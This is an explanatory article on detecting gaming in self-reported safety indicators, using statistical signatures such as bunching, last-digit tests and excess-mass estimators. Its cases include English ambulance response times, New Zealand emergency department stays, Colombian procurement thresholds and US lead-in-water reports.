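# Statistical signatures of gaming in reported safety indicators

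## How can reported numbers reveal that they have been gamed?

A safety indicator is a number that an organisation regularly reports to show how safely it operates, such as the time its ambulances take to reach a patient or the number of accidents at its plant in a year. Ministers, regulators and the public use such numbers to judge hospitals, railways and factories, and AI developers publish similar figures about their own products. Much of this data is self-reported, meaning that the organisation being judged also collects it. Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998) conducted 41 interviews at eight British hospital trusts and the bodies that oversaw them, and concluded in *The NHS Performance Framework* that hospital staff directly controlled many of the data used to hold them to account.

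Gaming means making a reported figure look better without making anything safer. Economists and statisticians have developed tests to detect it in the reported data. A statistical signature is a pattern that gaming tends to leave and that is rare in honestly reported data, such as waiting times that cluster just under a limit or accident counts that barely change from year to year.

A target is an indicator value that an organisation is rewarded for reaching or penalised for missing. In 2009, New Zealand's government required that 95% of patients be admitted, discharged or transferred from the emergency department within six hours. This rule contains two thresholds, six hours for each patient and 95% for the hospital. The penalty for missing the target was mild, consisting of published results and informal pressure from the Minister of Health, but *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department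 Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) still found gaming at all four hospitals it studied. *Beyond Targets* (Hamblin and Shuker, 2020) distinguishes the target from the measure it uses. A department has to know how long its patients stay to run safely, while the target is an outside constraint that uses this measure to promote some aim.

A reporting cutoff is the size, severity or deadline that decides whether an organisation must report an event, or how. Britain's perinatal mortality rate, which measures deaths around birth, had a cutoff at 28 weeks of pregnancy. Goddard and colleagues mention some suggestion that this cutoff influenced the timing that doctors recorded for deaths.

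### Definitions of gaming

Researchers disagree about what "gaming" covers, and much of the disagreement is about whether it includes lying. Kelman and Friedman, in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, define gaming as making performance on the measured dimension appear better when it is not. This definition does not exclude false entries in a log. They distinguish gaming from effort substitution, where an organisation neglects work that nobody measures.

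Smith (1995), in *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, divides the subject differently, separating misrepresentation from gaming. Goddard and colleagues, who word his distinction most clearly, define misrepresentation as the deliberate manipulation of data, from creative accounting to fraud, and gaming as a change of behaviour to gain a strategic advantage. Their example of gaming is the Soviet manager who had little reason to do well this year because next year's target would be based on this year's result. Under these definitions, tampering with the record is not gaming, whether or not it is legal.

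Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, instead draw the line at legality. They limit gaming to conduct that is "not unambiguously illegal" and compare it to tax avoidance, while they compare outright fabrication to tax evasion. The main form of gaming in their study is creative categorisation, which means recording money under whichever heading suits the spender. Entering a case under a convenient label is therefore gaming for Hood and Piotrowska but misrepresentation for Smith.

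Tenbensel and colleagues count falsification as one possible form of gaming. In this broad sense, gaming means making a reported figure look better without the improvement it is meant to show, whether by exploiting a loophole or by lying. This definition is practical for statistical work because a cluster of recorded patient stays just under six hours has the same shape whether clerks changed the times or porters moved patients into a side room.

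Which numbers count as "better" also depends on who provides the funding. Some chief executives told Goddard and colleagues that they could fairly easily lengthen their waiting lists to argue for a share of extra funding. An analyst therefore has to find out whether higher or lower numbers are rewarded before deciding where in the data to look.

### Six ways a figure can improve

*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) lists four situations that look the same to a ministry that sees only a met target: all is well, unmeasured work has suffered, staff have met the letter of the target while working against its purpose, or the organisation missed the target and hid the failure in the data. A more detailed list is more useful for testing, because different methods of gaming disturb different parts of the data.

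A reported figure can improve under a target because the operation became safer. Kelman and Friedman examined all 155 English hospital trusts under a rule that no emergency patient should wait more than four hours. They found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence for the harmful side effects that others had predicted. In New Zealand, the benefits came within the first 18 months and gaming intensified afterwards, so the same series of figures can reflect both real improvement and gaming.

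Staff can also change what they do just to improve the measure. Goddard and colleagues heard that emergency departments employed "hello nurses" to greet each patient within the required five minutes. In New Zealand, staff moved patients who were approaching the six-hour limit to short-stay units, where the target no longer applied.

Reclassification changes an event's label without changing the event. British hospitals under pressure to perform fewer of one minor operation on the womb could keep it out of the official return by listing it second on a patient's record, because the return included only the first procedure. One of the New Zealand hospitals enlarged the denominator instead, by counting patients whom family doctors had referred and who went straight through to the short-stay unit. By 2012, 24% of its emergency patients had a recorded stay of under 15 minutes. Every patient who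 went straight through counted as a success, which lowered the reported failure rate.

In the remaining methods, staff tamper with the record itself by altering, omitting or inventing entries. Interviewees at all four New Zealand hospitals described "clock-stopping", in which a colleague logged a patient as gone while the patient was still in the department. British hospitals left out clinics where a consultant was ill or called away, so that the remaining clinics met the 30-minute limit. A medical director admitted to Goddard and colleagues that he had proposed making up the figures on patients' complaints to save five hours of work. As his motive shows, invented numbers need not be flattering.

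The table pairs each method with the trace it may leave. A category share is the fraction of all recorded events that falls in one class, such as "serious".

| How the figure improves | Trace it may leave | When it leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| Safer operation | The whole spread of values moves, with no break at the target | Always, as far as signatures of gaming go |
| Behaviour aimed at the measure | Values crowd just inside the target | The damage falls on work outside the indicator |
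| Reclassification | One category share shrinks while a neighbouring one grows | Staff used the generous labels from the start |
| Altered record | A surplus just inside the target, a shortage just beyond it, odd last digits | The changes are small and widely scattered |
| Omitted record | Missing events on the side of the cutoff where the duty to report begins | Staff omit events regardless of size, date or type |
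| Invented record | A series that is too even, or digits in unlikely proportions | The inventor copies or simulates realistic values |

Random omission is the hardest kind of gaming to detect from reported numbers. If a plant leaves out a fifth of its accidents at random, the sizes, dates, digits and category shares of the rest follow the same patterns as the full set. Only the total is lower, and a safe plant would also report a low total.

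### The reasoning the tests share

Zitzewitz's *Forensic Economics* (2012) surveys research that uncovers hidden behaviour in many fields, from teachers who cheat on their pupils' exams to builders who skimp on road materials, and finds that these studies share approaches and limitations. Tests for gaming are a form of this research. The analyst states what honest data should look like, measures how far the reported data differ from that, and then considers what else could have caused the difference.

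Tenbensel and colleagues checked the last digits of patients' recorded stays between 360 and 369 minutes. Nothing about illness or treatment favours one final digit over another, so about 10% of these stays should end in zero. A stay ending in zero was recorded as exactly 360 minutes, the longest that met the target. Lines (2020) points out in *Games People Play*, a commentary on the study, that the share they found ranged from 11% to 38%.

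Rounding can also produce too many times ending in zero, because a clerk may record times to the nearest ten minutes without thinking of any target. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that poor recording at one English ambulance service made its response times cluster on every whole minute. But a habit of rounding should be older than the target. In New Zealand, the surplus of zeros appeared after the target was introduced in 2009, except at one hospital where it began earlier, and that hospital had set itself a six-hour target in 2008. This is good evidence against rounding as the whole explanation, though it would be weaker if the hospitals had changed their record systems at the same time.

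Such tests often fail because they misjudge what honest data look like. Hood and Piotrowska discuss a measure that several economists had used to detect creative accounting by governments, which subtracts a country's budget deficit from the yearly change in its debt. Over time the two should roughly match, so a persistent difference suggests hidden spending. The British difference rose sharply in the financial crisis of 2008 because the government was openly buying shares in collapsing banks, which added to the debt but not to the deficit. Yet the difference averaged close to zero over fifteen years, even though Hood and Piotrowska found in their case studies that gaming went on at a lower level, with departments shifting money between categories.

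### Chance, false alarms and power

Honest data also depart from expectation by chance, so a test needs a rule for how much departure to allow. For example, a referee who suspects that a coin favours heads might toss it 20 times and get 15 heads. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 2.1% of sets of 20 tosses. This percentage is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the honest description is true.

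Suppose the referee had decided beforehand to flag every coin that gives 15 heads or more. The false alarm rate of a test is how often it flags honest data, which here is the same 2.1%. Power is how often the test flags gamed data, and it depends on the size of the cheat. The test catches a coin loaded to land heads 70% of the time in 42% of trials, but catches one loaded to 60% in only 13%. More tosses increase the power. With 100 tosses and a threshold of 60 heads, the power against the 60% coin rises to 54%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

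A weak test often misses gaming, so a clean result from one is poor evidence that the reported numbers are honest. The p-value is not the probability that they are honest, because that probability also depends on how common gaming is.

A p-value addresses only whether chance could explain a pattern. A mint can make a slightly unbalanced coin without intending to deceive, and with enough tosses the test will detect the imbalance. Hospital records cover many thousands of visits, so even a trivial quirk in recording can produce a tiny p-value. With that much data, looking for other causes matters far more than getting an even smaller p-value.

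### Event records and published totals

The tests an analyst can run depend on what the organisation releases. Event-level records have one row for each event, with its time, type and severity, while published totals add those rows up. New Zealand's 20 district health boards reported their performance every three months. At one of the four hospitals that Tenbensel and colleagues studied, the share of patients whose stay was within six hours rose from 80.7% before the target to 94.9% at the end of 2012. Any method in the table could have produced those two percentages. Tenbensel and colleagues could go further because they obtained the recorded lengths of stay at all four hospitals over six years.

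Analysts need event-level records to test for a cluster of events just inside a time limit, a gap at a reporting cutoff, or unusual patterns in the last digits of recorded times. Published totals are enough to check whether a long series of counts is too smooth and, if they are broken down by category, whether category shares have shifted. Digit tests can also use totals, but they need a great many of them, and rounding destroys the evidence.

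Totals can also cluster just past a target when the target applies to the totals themselves. Twenty boards reporting quarterly against a 95% target produce 80 percentages a year, and an analyst could check whether suspiciously many fall just above 95%. If they do, some boards have probably gamed the figure, but the percentages alone would not show which patients were involved or how it was done.

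### Why not simply check?

A backcheck is an independent second measurement made to check the first, such as one taken by an observer with a stopwatch in the emergency department. It compares the record with what happened, whereas a statistical signature only compares the record with what was expected. Tenbensel and colleagues blame the New Zealand gaming on the lack of any independent verification, and they consider gaming inevitable under that design.

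Cost is the usual obstacle to backchecks. Hamblin and Shuker observe that collecting data is expensive, and that collecting data about how it was collected is even more expensive. A backcheck also has to happen at the time, because nobody can now observe when a patient left a ward in 2011. The observer needs the organisation's permission or a legal power to enter, whereas anyone who holds the records can test them, even years later. Tenbensel and colleagues recommend routine monitoring of last digits and of crowding at the limit, which they say a ministry could easily do. Lines wants such analyses to become the norm, along with independent audits.

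Statistical signatures work best when followed by direct inquiry. Bevan and Hood repeat an older description of most performance indicators as "tin openers rather than dials", meaning that they prompt an inquiry without giving the answer. Signatures are useful in the same way, since an auditor with a small budget can use them to choose which hospital to visit. In New Zealand, the follow-up came from 68 interviews that a researcher had conducted for another purpose. Staff at all four hospitals brought up clock-stopping, although she had asked no specific questions about gaming.

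However, backchecks can also miss gaming when the recorded times are accurate. If staff moved a patient to a short-stay bed at five hours and fifty minutes while the patient was still waiting for the same ward, an observer with a stopwatch would have confirmed the record. The cluster of stays just under six hours would still appear in the data.

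## What does a pile-up of values just inside a target show?

Economists call it bunching when more reported values lie just on the favourable side of a threshold than would in a smooth distribution. England's ambulance services are a well-documented case, because inspectors obtained the recorded response times of every service and could compare their distributions.

In the late 1990s, the government told ambulance trusts, the public bodies that ran the service in each area, to sort emergency calls into three categories. Category A was for calls that might be immediately life-threatening, and trusts had to reach 75% of these within eight minutes by March 2001. Bevan and Hamblin followed 28 trusts that had not merged with others. In the last year before the deadline, only three of them met the target, and 17 fell below 65%.

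From 2002 to 2005, each ambulance trust also received an annual rating of zero to three stars. A result under 65% on category A calls carried enough penalty points to cause a zero rating on its own. Chief executives had good reason to fear a zero, because when the ratings began with hospitals in 2001, twelve hospitals got no stars and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. By 2004–05, 26 of 31 ambulance trusts reported that they had met the eight-minute target. A common view in the service was that a crew who took 8.01 minutes and saved the patient had failed.

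### Shapes around eight minutes

The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the National Health Service at the time, found that staff at one ambulance service had "corrected" response times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. It reanalysed data from all English ambulance services and found manual corrections in around a third of them.

The commission was cautious about calling this cheating. The Independent's *Ambulance trusts 'give false 999 figures'*, published before the full findings, put the share at half of all trusts and reported that the inspectors could not tell deliberate fiddling from a lack of proper recording systems. When the findings came out, Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003) quoted the commission's acting chief executive, Jocelyn Cornwell. She blamed the pressure staff were under to give the right answer, and loyalty to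 the trust that had become "misplaced zeal".

The investigation relied on plots of the number of calls at each response time. One service's plot had the shape that the inspectors expected of uncorrected data, a noisy decline with no obvious jump at eight minutes. Others had a small or more marked drop at the limit, one trust's had a bulge around eight minutes, and another's had a large spike there. Bevan and Hamblin infer from the drops, bulge and spike that someone in these trusts had reassigned calls from just over eight minutes to eight minutes or less. The shapes may differ because staff chose the false times in different ways. Entering 8:00 every time would produce a spike, whereas picking various plausible times under the limit would produce a bulge.

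The service whose times clustered on every whole minute had a row of spikes instead. That pattern suggests rounding, because nobody gains from turning 10:40 into 11:00. Rounding can still make the figures look better by accident. A response time of 8:20 is recorded as 8:00, which meets the target, while a time of 7:40 is also rounded to 8:00 and still meets it.

### The commission's test

For trusts with a clear break at eight minutes, the commission estimated how many calls were missing from the minute after it. It took the category A calls with response times between 7:01 and 8:00 and fitted a regression of the number of calls on the response time, giving more weight to times with more calls. It then extended the fitted line by a minute, added up the calls predicted between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared this total with the number the trust had recorded in that minute. A density test shows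 only whether the frequency jumps at the threshold.

The predicted total has a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the recorded total 95 times out of 100 if the line still holds. The recorded total lay outside this interval in most of the trusts where the commission judged the break significant.

The result can be used to correct a trust's reported performance. In an invented example, a trust answers 4,000 category A calls in a year and reports that it reached 76% of them within eight minutes. The line predicts 600 calls between 8:01 and 9:00, but the trust recorded only 420. Chance alone typically moves a count of 600 up or down by about 24 (the square root of 600), so 420 is far below the 95% interval of roughly 550 to 650, which would be somewhat wider after allowing for uncertainty in the line. The 180 missing calls are 4.5% of 4,000, so 4.5 percentage points of the reported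 performance are in doubt. If staff moved all 180 across the limit, the true figure is 71.5% and the trust missed its target.

This correction can be too large, because calls that staff moved below eight minutes probably landed between 7:01 and 8:00, the minute the commission used to fit the line. If staff spread the false times evenly over that minute, each moved call adds one to the prediction for the next minute and removes one from the count recorded there, so the gap is twice the number of moved calls. In the invented trust, a gap of 180 would mean that staff had moved 90 calls, and the true figure would be 73.75%. If staff favoured times close to 8:00, the line would also tilt upwards and the overestimate would be larger.

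The test's false alarm rate is also hard to estimate. The commission ran the test on trusts whose plots already looked broken, so the results do not show how often an honest trust would have failed.

### How much the corrections mattered

The commission estimated that the corrections improved a trust's performance by at most 6%. Public Finance gave a range of 2% to 6% for the trusts involved. Bevan and Hamblin compare this with improvements of up to 20% since 1999 and conclude that most of the gain was real. Some services gained more. In London, the share of category A calls that crews reached in time rose from 40% to 75.1% under an improvement plan.

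A correction of 6% is small compared with gains of that size, but large compared with the distance between many trusts and the target. Under the 2004–05 thresholds, a trust at 76% had achieved the target, while a trust at 71.5% had underachieved and received two penalty points. So the national improvement could be mostly real while some trusts did not deserve their results.

The 6% also covers only manual changes to the times. Bevan and Hamblin were more concerned about trusts' differing definitions of a category A call and uncertainty about when the clock started and stopped. If a trust starts the clock 30 seconds late, every recorded response time is 30 seconds too short. The commission's test would not detect this, because the whole distribution shifts towards zero without a break at eight minutes.

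After whistle-blowers at one trust contacted the health service's counter-fraud office and the Department of Health audited every trust, *Ambulance trusts 'reported 999 response times incorrectly'* (Kirby, 2006) named six that had misreported their times: West Yorkshire, South Yorkshire, Cumbria, West Midlands, West Country and Staffordshire. Some had started the clock too late, some had servers whose clocks disagreed, and others had changed a call's category after the job was done. According to *Trusts misreported response times* (Public Finance, 2006), the commission had found in 2002 and 2003 that at least three of the six (South Yorkshire, West Midlands and West Yorkshire) had deliberately changed recorded times to meet the target.

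The department asked the trusts to consider disciplinary action and promised follow-up audits. It also agreed with software suppliers that, from April 2007, only the suppliers could change trusts' control-room systems, and they would need the department's approval. After an adjustment for the six trusts, the official estimate for England in 2005–06 was 74%, just short of the target.

The department's list was probably incomplete. It named six trusts in August 2006 but left out Wiltshire, which the Commission for Health Improvement had earlier found to be one of the worst offenders. In 2007 the Audit Commission, a separate body that audited public services, reported that control-room staff at the former Wiltshire trust had manually changed the response times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. For Wiltshire, the earlier plots were a better guide than the department's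 audit.

### The spike at six hours

Tenbensel and colleagues measured bunching more simply in their study of New Zealand's emergency departments. They took the patients whom each hospital went on to admit to a ward and divided their recorded stays into steps of 15 minutes. The height of the spike at the six-hour limit is

a − (b + c)/2

where a is the percentage of these patients with a stay of 346 to 360 minutes, b the percentage in the step before (331 to 345 minutes) and c the percentage in the step after (361 to 375 minutes). If the three steps hold 9%, 4% and 2% of patients, the height is 6. The average of the two neighbours serves as the estimate of what the middle step would hold without the target.

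Gaming also distorts one of those neighbours. When staff shift a patient from 365 minutes to 355, the patient leaves step c and enters step a, so shifting 1% of patients this way raises the height by 1.5 points. A height of 6 could therefore mean that staff shifted 4% of patients from just beyond the limit, or 6% who would all otherwise have stayed much longer. Both figures assume that honest data would follow a straight line through the neighbours.

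The second measure, described earlier, is the share of stays between 360 and 369 minutes that end in zero. It reflects more than how staff recorded digits, because 360 minutes met the target and 361 did not. If staff really hurried patients out before the limit, there would be fewer stays of 361 to 369 minutes, and the share at exactly 360 would rise without any false entry. An excess of zeros here is therefore evidence that staff reacted to the limit, possibly by falsifying times.

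| Hospital | Within six hours, April–June 2009 | Within six hours, October–December 2012 | Spike height in 2012 | Share of 360–369 minute stays recorded as 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 94.9% | Over 8 | Largest and steepest rise after 2009 |
| 2 | 78.7% | 96.2% | About 4 | Gradual rise from 2008, peak of 24% in 2011 |
| 3 | 62.6% | 84.8% | About 4 | Small rise until 2011, then steeper |
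| 4 | 55.5% | 97.8% | About 4 | Small rise until 2011, then much steeper |

In 2009 only Hospital 2, which already had its own six-hour target, had a visible spike, and it was small. By 2012 all four hospitals had one. Hospital 4 improved most on the official measure, rising from the lowest result to the highest, partly because it counted patients sent straight to its short-stay unit as emergency visits.

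The interviews helped to explain why Hospitals 1 and 4 gamed the most, although they had little else in common. Hospital 1 was in a small city and had spent only $6.44 per emergency visit on meeting the target. Its new chief executive put direct pressure on emergency staff, who had few places to put patients and used ward corridors and a few observation beds. No surgical registrar worked there overnight, so a surgical patient who arrived at 10 pm would stay until nearly 4 am and then move to an assessment unit, which ended the time counted toward the target. Hospital 4 spent $32.32 per visit and opened a larger department with a short-stay unit in early 2011. Its gaming came from senior managers' plans for the whole hospital.

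At Hospital 2, an interviewee attributed the clock-stopping to charge nurses and called it unsafe. Some staff at Hospital 3 refused to go along with it, and one objected that the department needed to know who was there. Hospital 3 was also the only one of the four that clearly failed to reach the target by the end of 2012.

Tenbensel and colleagues found more gaming in the hospitals that were closer to the target, although earlier research had led them to expect the most gaming among the worst performers. The result rests on only four hospitals, but it makes sense because altering a few records can easily raise a hospital from 94% to the 95% target but cannot raise one from 60%. An auditor who visits only the worst performers may therefore miss the hospitals where gaming is more common.

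### The excess-mass estimator

Both calculations use a few neighbouring values to predict what honest data would look like. Tax economists developed a method that uses much more of the distribution, to measure how many people report an income just below the point where a higher tax rate begins. The method estimates how the values would be spread if nobody had an incentive at the threshold, which is called the counterfactual distribution. It then estimates the excess mass, which is the number of reports near the threshold beyond what the counterfactual distribution predicts.

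*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) applies this analysis to more than 500,000 government purchases in Colombia between 2015 and 2026. A public body must estimate the value of each purchase, and the estimate helps determine which procedure it has to follow. Below the small-purchase threshold, it can publish a five-day invitation and accept the lowest price. Larger purchases need a more demanding procedure, and above a second threshold, ten times higher, the default is an open tender. As in the ambulance case, the officials who supply the number benefit when it falls on one side of a threshold, although these estimates are not safety indicators.

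The analysis begins by dividing each estimated value by the threshold that applied to that buyer in that year, so that the threshold is always at 1. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño then count the purchases in bins, each as wide as 1% of the threshold, from 0.5 to 1.5. They exclude a window around the threshold, from 0.95 to 1.04, where they expect manipulation to have distorted the counts. To the bins outside this window they fit a polynomial, a flexible smooth curve:

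cⱼ = β₀ + β₁(zⱼ − 1) + β₂(zⱼ − 1)² + … + βₚ(zⱼ − 1)ᵖ

Here zⱼ is the position of bin j, cⱼ is the number of purchases that the curve predicts there, and the β values are chosen to fit the data. The curve continues across the excluded window, where it serves as the counterfactual distribution. If nⱼ is the actual number of purchases in bin j, then

B = the sum of (nⱼ − cⱼ) over the bins from 0.95 to 1

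M = the sum of (cⱼ − nⱼ) over the bins from 1 to 1.04

B is the excess mass just below the threshold, and M is the missing mass just above it. Because the curve is fitted without data from the window, the moved purchases cannot inflate the prediction as they could in the ambulance test, if the window is wide enough to contain them.

At the small-purchase threshold, the excess, B, was 49,631 purchases, or 86% of those in the last five per cent below the threshold. About a quarter of the excess, 12,561 purchases, had an estimated value exactly equal to the threshold, which is legal. At the tender threshold, the excess was 3,157 purchases, or 63% of those in the last five per cent.

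The study also gives some idea of how the manipulation affected competition and prices. Purchases that officials had pushed below the tender threshold attracted 3.5 bidders on average, compared with 7.0 for purchases just above it, and the discount on the estimated price was 4.6%, compared with 8.7%. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño warn that these comparisons are descriptive, since buyers who manipulate may choose unusual purchases.

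### Where the extra values came from

If buyers only trimmed estimates from slightly above the threshold to slightly below it, each extra purchase below would mean one purchase missing from above, so the missing mass (M) should equal the excess mass (B). Analysts often impose this by widening the upper end of the excluded window until M equals B. This worked reasonably well at the tender threshold, where extending the window to 1.23 gave an excess of 2,760 purchases and a missing mass of 2,890.

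At the small-purchase threshold, the excess below never matched the missing mass above. Even with the window extended to 1.25, the study's maximum, the excess was 45,463 and the missing mass only 29,759. When other public bodies replaced the polynomial as the counterfactual, the missing mass was just 31% of the excess, even counting gaps up to one and a half times the threshold. Most of the extra small purchases therefore did not begin as slightly larger ones.

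Buyers might instead have split large purchases into small ones, or moved purchases from other procedures, such as contracts they would otherwise have awarded directly. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for splitting by checking whether the same body had bought similar things within 45 days. They found some, but far too little to account for the excess. They have not yet reconciled their result with an earlier study of national agencies by Ivars and Olave Cruz, which found that the missing mass nearly matched the excess.

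The same accounting would be useful for response times. If an ambulance trust had 200 more calls than expected just under eight minutes and 200 fewer just over, the obvious explanation would be that staff had taken a few seconds off the recorded times of late calls. A surplus with no gap nearby would suggest that the extra calls had taken much longer or come from another category. If calls were missing just over eight minutes and there was no surplus, staff might have deleted late calls from the record.

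### The assumed counterfactual

The counterfactual distribution is an assumption, since nobody has seen what the values inside the window would have been without the threshold. Two curves can fit the surrounding bins equally well and still differ inside the window. In the Colombian study, the estimated excess at the small-purchase threshold ranged from 42,447 to 58,917 across 80 combinations of curve and window. All of these estimates are well above zero, but their range is several times the standard error of 2,076 on the main estimate, so the choice of method mattered more than chance variation between buyers.

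Goff's *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* describes a dispute over this problem among economists who use bunching to measure how people respond to taxes. All sides can accept that a spike at a tax threshold is strong evidence of some response, as long as incomes would have been smoothly distributed without the threshold. But Blomquist and colleagues (in 2021) and Bertanha and colleagues (in 2023) argued that the size of the response is harder to establish, because the analyst must extend the distribution from one side of the threshold to the other, where it is unobserved, and the result depends on how the analyst does so. Goff complains that researchers often acknowledge this warning and then fit a polynomial anyway.

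Researchers can rely less on a curve if they find a comparison group with no reason to care about the threshold. Colombia has such groups because public bodies with larger budgets have higher thresholds. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used the larger bodies' purchases, at the same peso values and in the same year, to predict what smaller bodies would have done. For the two of five budget groups it covered, this method gave an excess of 41,165 small purchases, while the polynomial gave 34,223. The curve was therefore noticeably off, but both methods found a real pile-up.

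The English ambulance data contained possible comparison groups too. The same control rooms also handled category B calls, which were serious but not immediately life-threatening and had no eight-minute target in the star ratings. Wales had the same target for category A calls but no star ratings. A break at eight minutes that appeared only in English category A calls would have been hard to attribute to road conditions or timekeeping.

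Goff's answer is partial identification, which gives a range based on the data and modest assumptions instead of a single number that needs strong ones. He wants to bound the average response of the people who bunch, such as how much income they gave up or hid because of the tax. He assumes only that the unseen part of the distribution has a certain general shape, not that it follows a specific curve.

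His preferred restriction, bi-log-concavity, requires the logarithm of the share of values at or below each point to be concave, or bend downwards, and the logarithm of the share above each point to do the same. This prevents the distribution from rising or falling too abruptly inside the window. Combined with a limit on how far people's ranking may change between the two tax rules, this restriction gives a lower and an upper bound. A stronger restriction, that the distribution is flat near the threshold, gives a single answer. With no restriction, the bounds are too wide to be useful.

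The shape restriction is still an assumption, but an analyst can check it against a reference distribution, such as incomes from before the tax threshold existed. Goff did this with data extracted from the plots of 27 published bunching studies, two thirds of which included a reference distribution. Bi-log-concavity usually held, but it failed in a substantial minority, although often by a small amount. The failures were mainly in studies of things other than money. Safety indicators are mostly times and counts, so it would be wise to check the restriction again before relying on it for ambulance calls.

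Reporting a range is useful even without Goff's formulas. Suppose an analyst studying the invented ambulance trust doubts the line's prediction of 600 calls and will say only that the true number between 8:01 and 9:00 was from 480 to 700. The trust recorded 420, so between 60 and 280 calls are missing, and its true performance was between 69% and 74.5%. The analyst cannot say how many response times staff altered, but can say that the trust missed its 75% target. If the lower limit were 450, as few as 30 calls might be missing, so the true figure could be as high as 75.25% and the trust might have met the target.

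## How can gaming be told apart from honest causes of a pile-up?

Values can crowd just inside a target without anyone falsifying a record. Clerks may round their readings to a number that happens to be the target. Staff may work harder on cases that are about to miss the target, in which case the recorded values are true. The regulator may have set the target at a level that most organisations already met. The excess-mass estimator can give a large result in all of these situations, so the analyst needs another observation that would differ if the records were false.

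### Rounding

Targets are usually round numbers, and people who read clocks and instruments tend to write down round numbers. This makes gaming harder to detect in reports of lead in American drinking water. Under the federal Lead and Copper Rule, a public water system tests samples from its customers' taps and calculates the 90th percentile, the lead level that nine out of ten samples do not exceed. According to *Questionable Lead Reporting for Drinking Water Virtually Vanished After Flint Water Crisis*, an announcement by UMass Amherst, a system that reports more than 0.015 milligrams per litre must take costly corrective steps and notify the public, while one that reports more than 0.005 must keep testing frequently. About 50,000 systems report these figures themselves. A system with a true result of 0.016 therefore has a reason to write 0.015, but an honest technician who rounds to the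 nearest 0.005 would write the same number.

Andarge, Ghanem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Threshold Manipulation in the Presence of Rounding* that existing methods assume data would have a continuous distribution, with no heaps, if nobody manipulated them. These methods therefore count every heap at a threshold as manipulation. Their own methods allow for rounding when testing for manipulation and measuring its size.

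Rounding can account for part of a pile-up. Suppose a smooth curve predicts that 100 water systems will report a lead level of 0.010, 60 will report 0.015 and 40 will report 0.020, but the actual numbers are 150, 130 and 60. There are 70 more reports at 0.015 than the curve predicts. However, 0.010 and 0.020 each have 1.5 times as many reports as predicted, even though a system gains nothing by choosing those values. If rounding has the same effect at 0.015, 90 systems would honestly report that value, and the excess is only 40.

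*Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (2024) describes a general way to make this correction by adding terms for round numbers to the fitted curve, so that the counterfactual distribution also has heaps. The analyst still has to choose how rounding works. In the example, rounding multiplied the number of reports by 1.5. If rounding instead adds a fixed number of reports at each round value, that number can be estimated as 35, the average of the two neighbouring heaps. Then 95 systems would honestly report 0.015, and the excess falls to 35.

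An earlier version of the lead study used censored maximum likelihood instead, according to its abstract in the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists' conference programme, *Intended and Unintended Effects of New Technologies* (2022). Maximum likelihood chooses the distribution that makes the observed data most probable, and the censored form can handle values known only to lie within a range. This is useful for rounded data, because a report of 0.010 may mean only that the true level was near 0.010.

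Other round numbers are a poor comparison if people favour the threshold value for an honest reason that applies only to it. For example, a laboratory might print the legal limit on its forms, where technicians see it as they record results. The analyst then needs to compare the data with a group or period in which the same number had no special reward, or in which cheating had become riskier.

The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, which exposed thousands of people to dangerous lead levels, provided such a change. Andarge and colleagues studied water systems' lead reports from 2011 to 2020. Before the crisis led to a state of emergency in 2016, about 3% of medium-sized systems and 0.5% of small ones reported lead levels rounded exactly to the federal threshold, which was unlikely to happen by chance. Afterwards, these clusters almost disappeared.

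A scandal in another city should not by itself end a habit of rounding, but this one also brought federal scrutiny and new guidance on testing, and technicians may have started to record more exact figures. If that were the whole explanation, the heaps at other round numbers should have shrunk too. It therefore helps to use a method that accounts for rounding before comparing the two periods.

The study does not allege deliberate fraud. The pattern appeared mostly in Alabama among small systems but throughout the country among medium-sized ones. A cluster in one state could come from the habits of a shared laboratory or a state office, so an investigator should look there before assuming that many small utilities each chose to cheat. The 3% also may not include other kinds of gaming, such as sampling lower-risk homes, which the new federal guidance discouraged. That practice can lower the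 reported level without producing a heap exactly at the threshold.

Rounding is easier to rule out when the value that most benefits the reporter is not a round number. The US Department of Transportation counts a flight as late if it arrives 15 minutes or more after its scheduled time, so the longest delay an airline can report as on time is 14 minutes. Forbes, Lederman and Tombe (2011), in *Quality Disclosure and Gaming*, plotted arrival delays at ten large airlines in the late 1990s. The plot had spikes about every five minutes, at delays such as 0, 5 and 10 minutes, because some airlines rounded their times. But the next spike was at 14 minutes instead of 15, which rounding to the nearest five minutes cannot explain.

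### A limit that most already meet

Regulators often choose limits that organisations can realistically meet. *US drinking water quality* notes that the Environmental Protection Agency based its 0.015 mg/L lead level on feasibility, although its health goal is zero. When a regulator sets a limit slightly above the usual result, many honest results will lie just below it.

A change in the limit can help show whether a pile-up is a reaction to it. In an invented example, a government tightens its limit for a pollutant in car exhaust from 100 units to 80. Most test results had been around 90. If that was simply what the engines emitted, the results should stay around 90 and most cars should now fail. If the results instead gather just below 80, someone is reacting to the limit. Mechanics may have repaired the engines, or testers may have changed the readings. The timing can help distinguish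 these, since testers can start writing down lower numbers on the day the new limit takes effect, while thousands of repairs would take longer.

Colombia's purchasing rules provide a real example, because the thresholds in pesos rise each year with the minimum wage. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the spike moved to the new threshold each year, while the spikes at round peso values stayed where they were. When they applied their estimator to the wrong year's threshold, which was 3.5% to 23% away from the right one, they found no excess there. Neither rounding nor a natural cluster of purchase sizes would follow the threshold like this.

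A pile-up can move with the threshold even if nobody lied. Buyers could have really bought less to fit under each new threshold, just as mechanics could have repaired the cars.

### Real effort in emergency departments

The hardest explanation to rule out is that staff really worked faster when a case was about to miss the target. England's four-hour rule for emergency patients is well suited to studying this because hospital records include how patients were treated and whether they survived.

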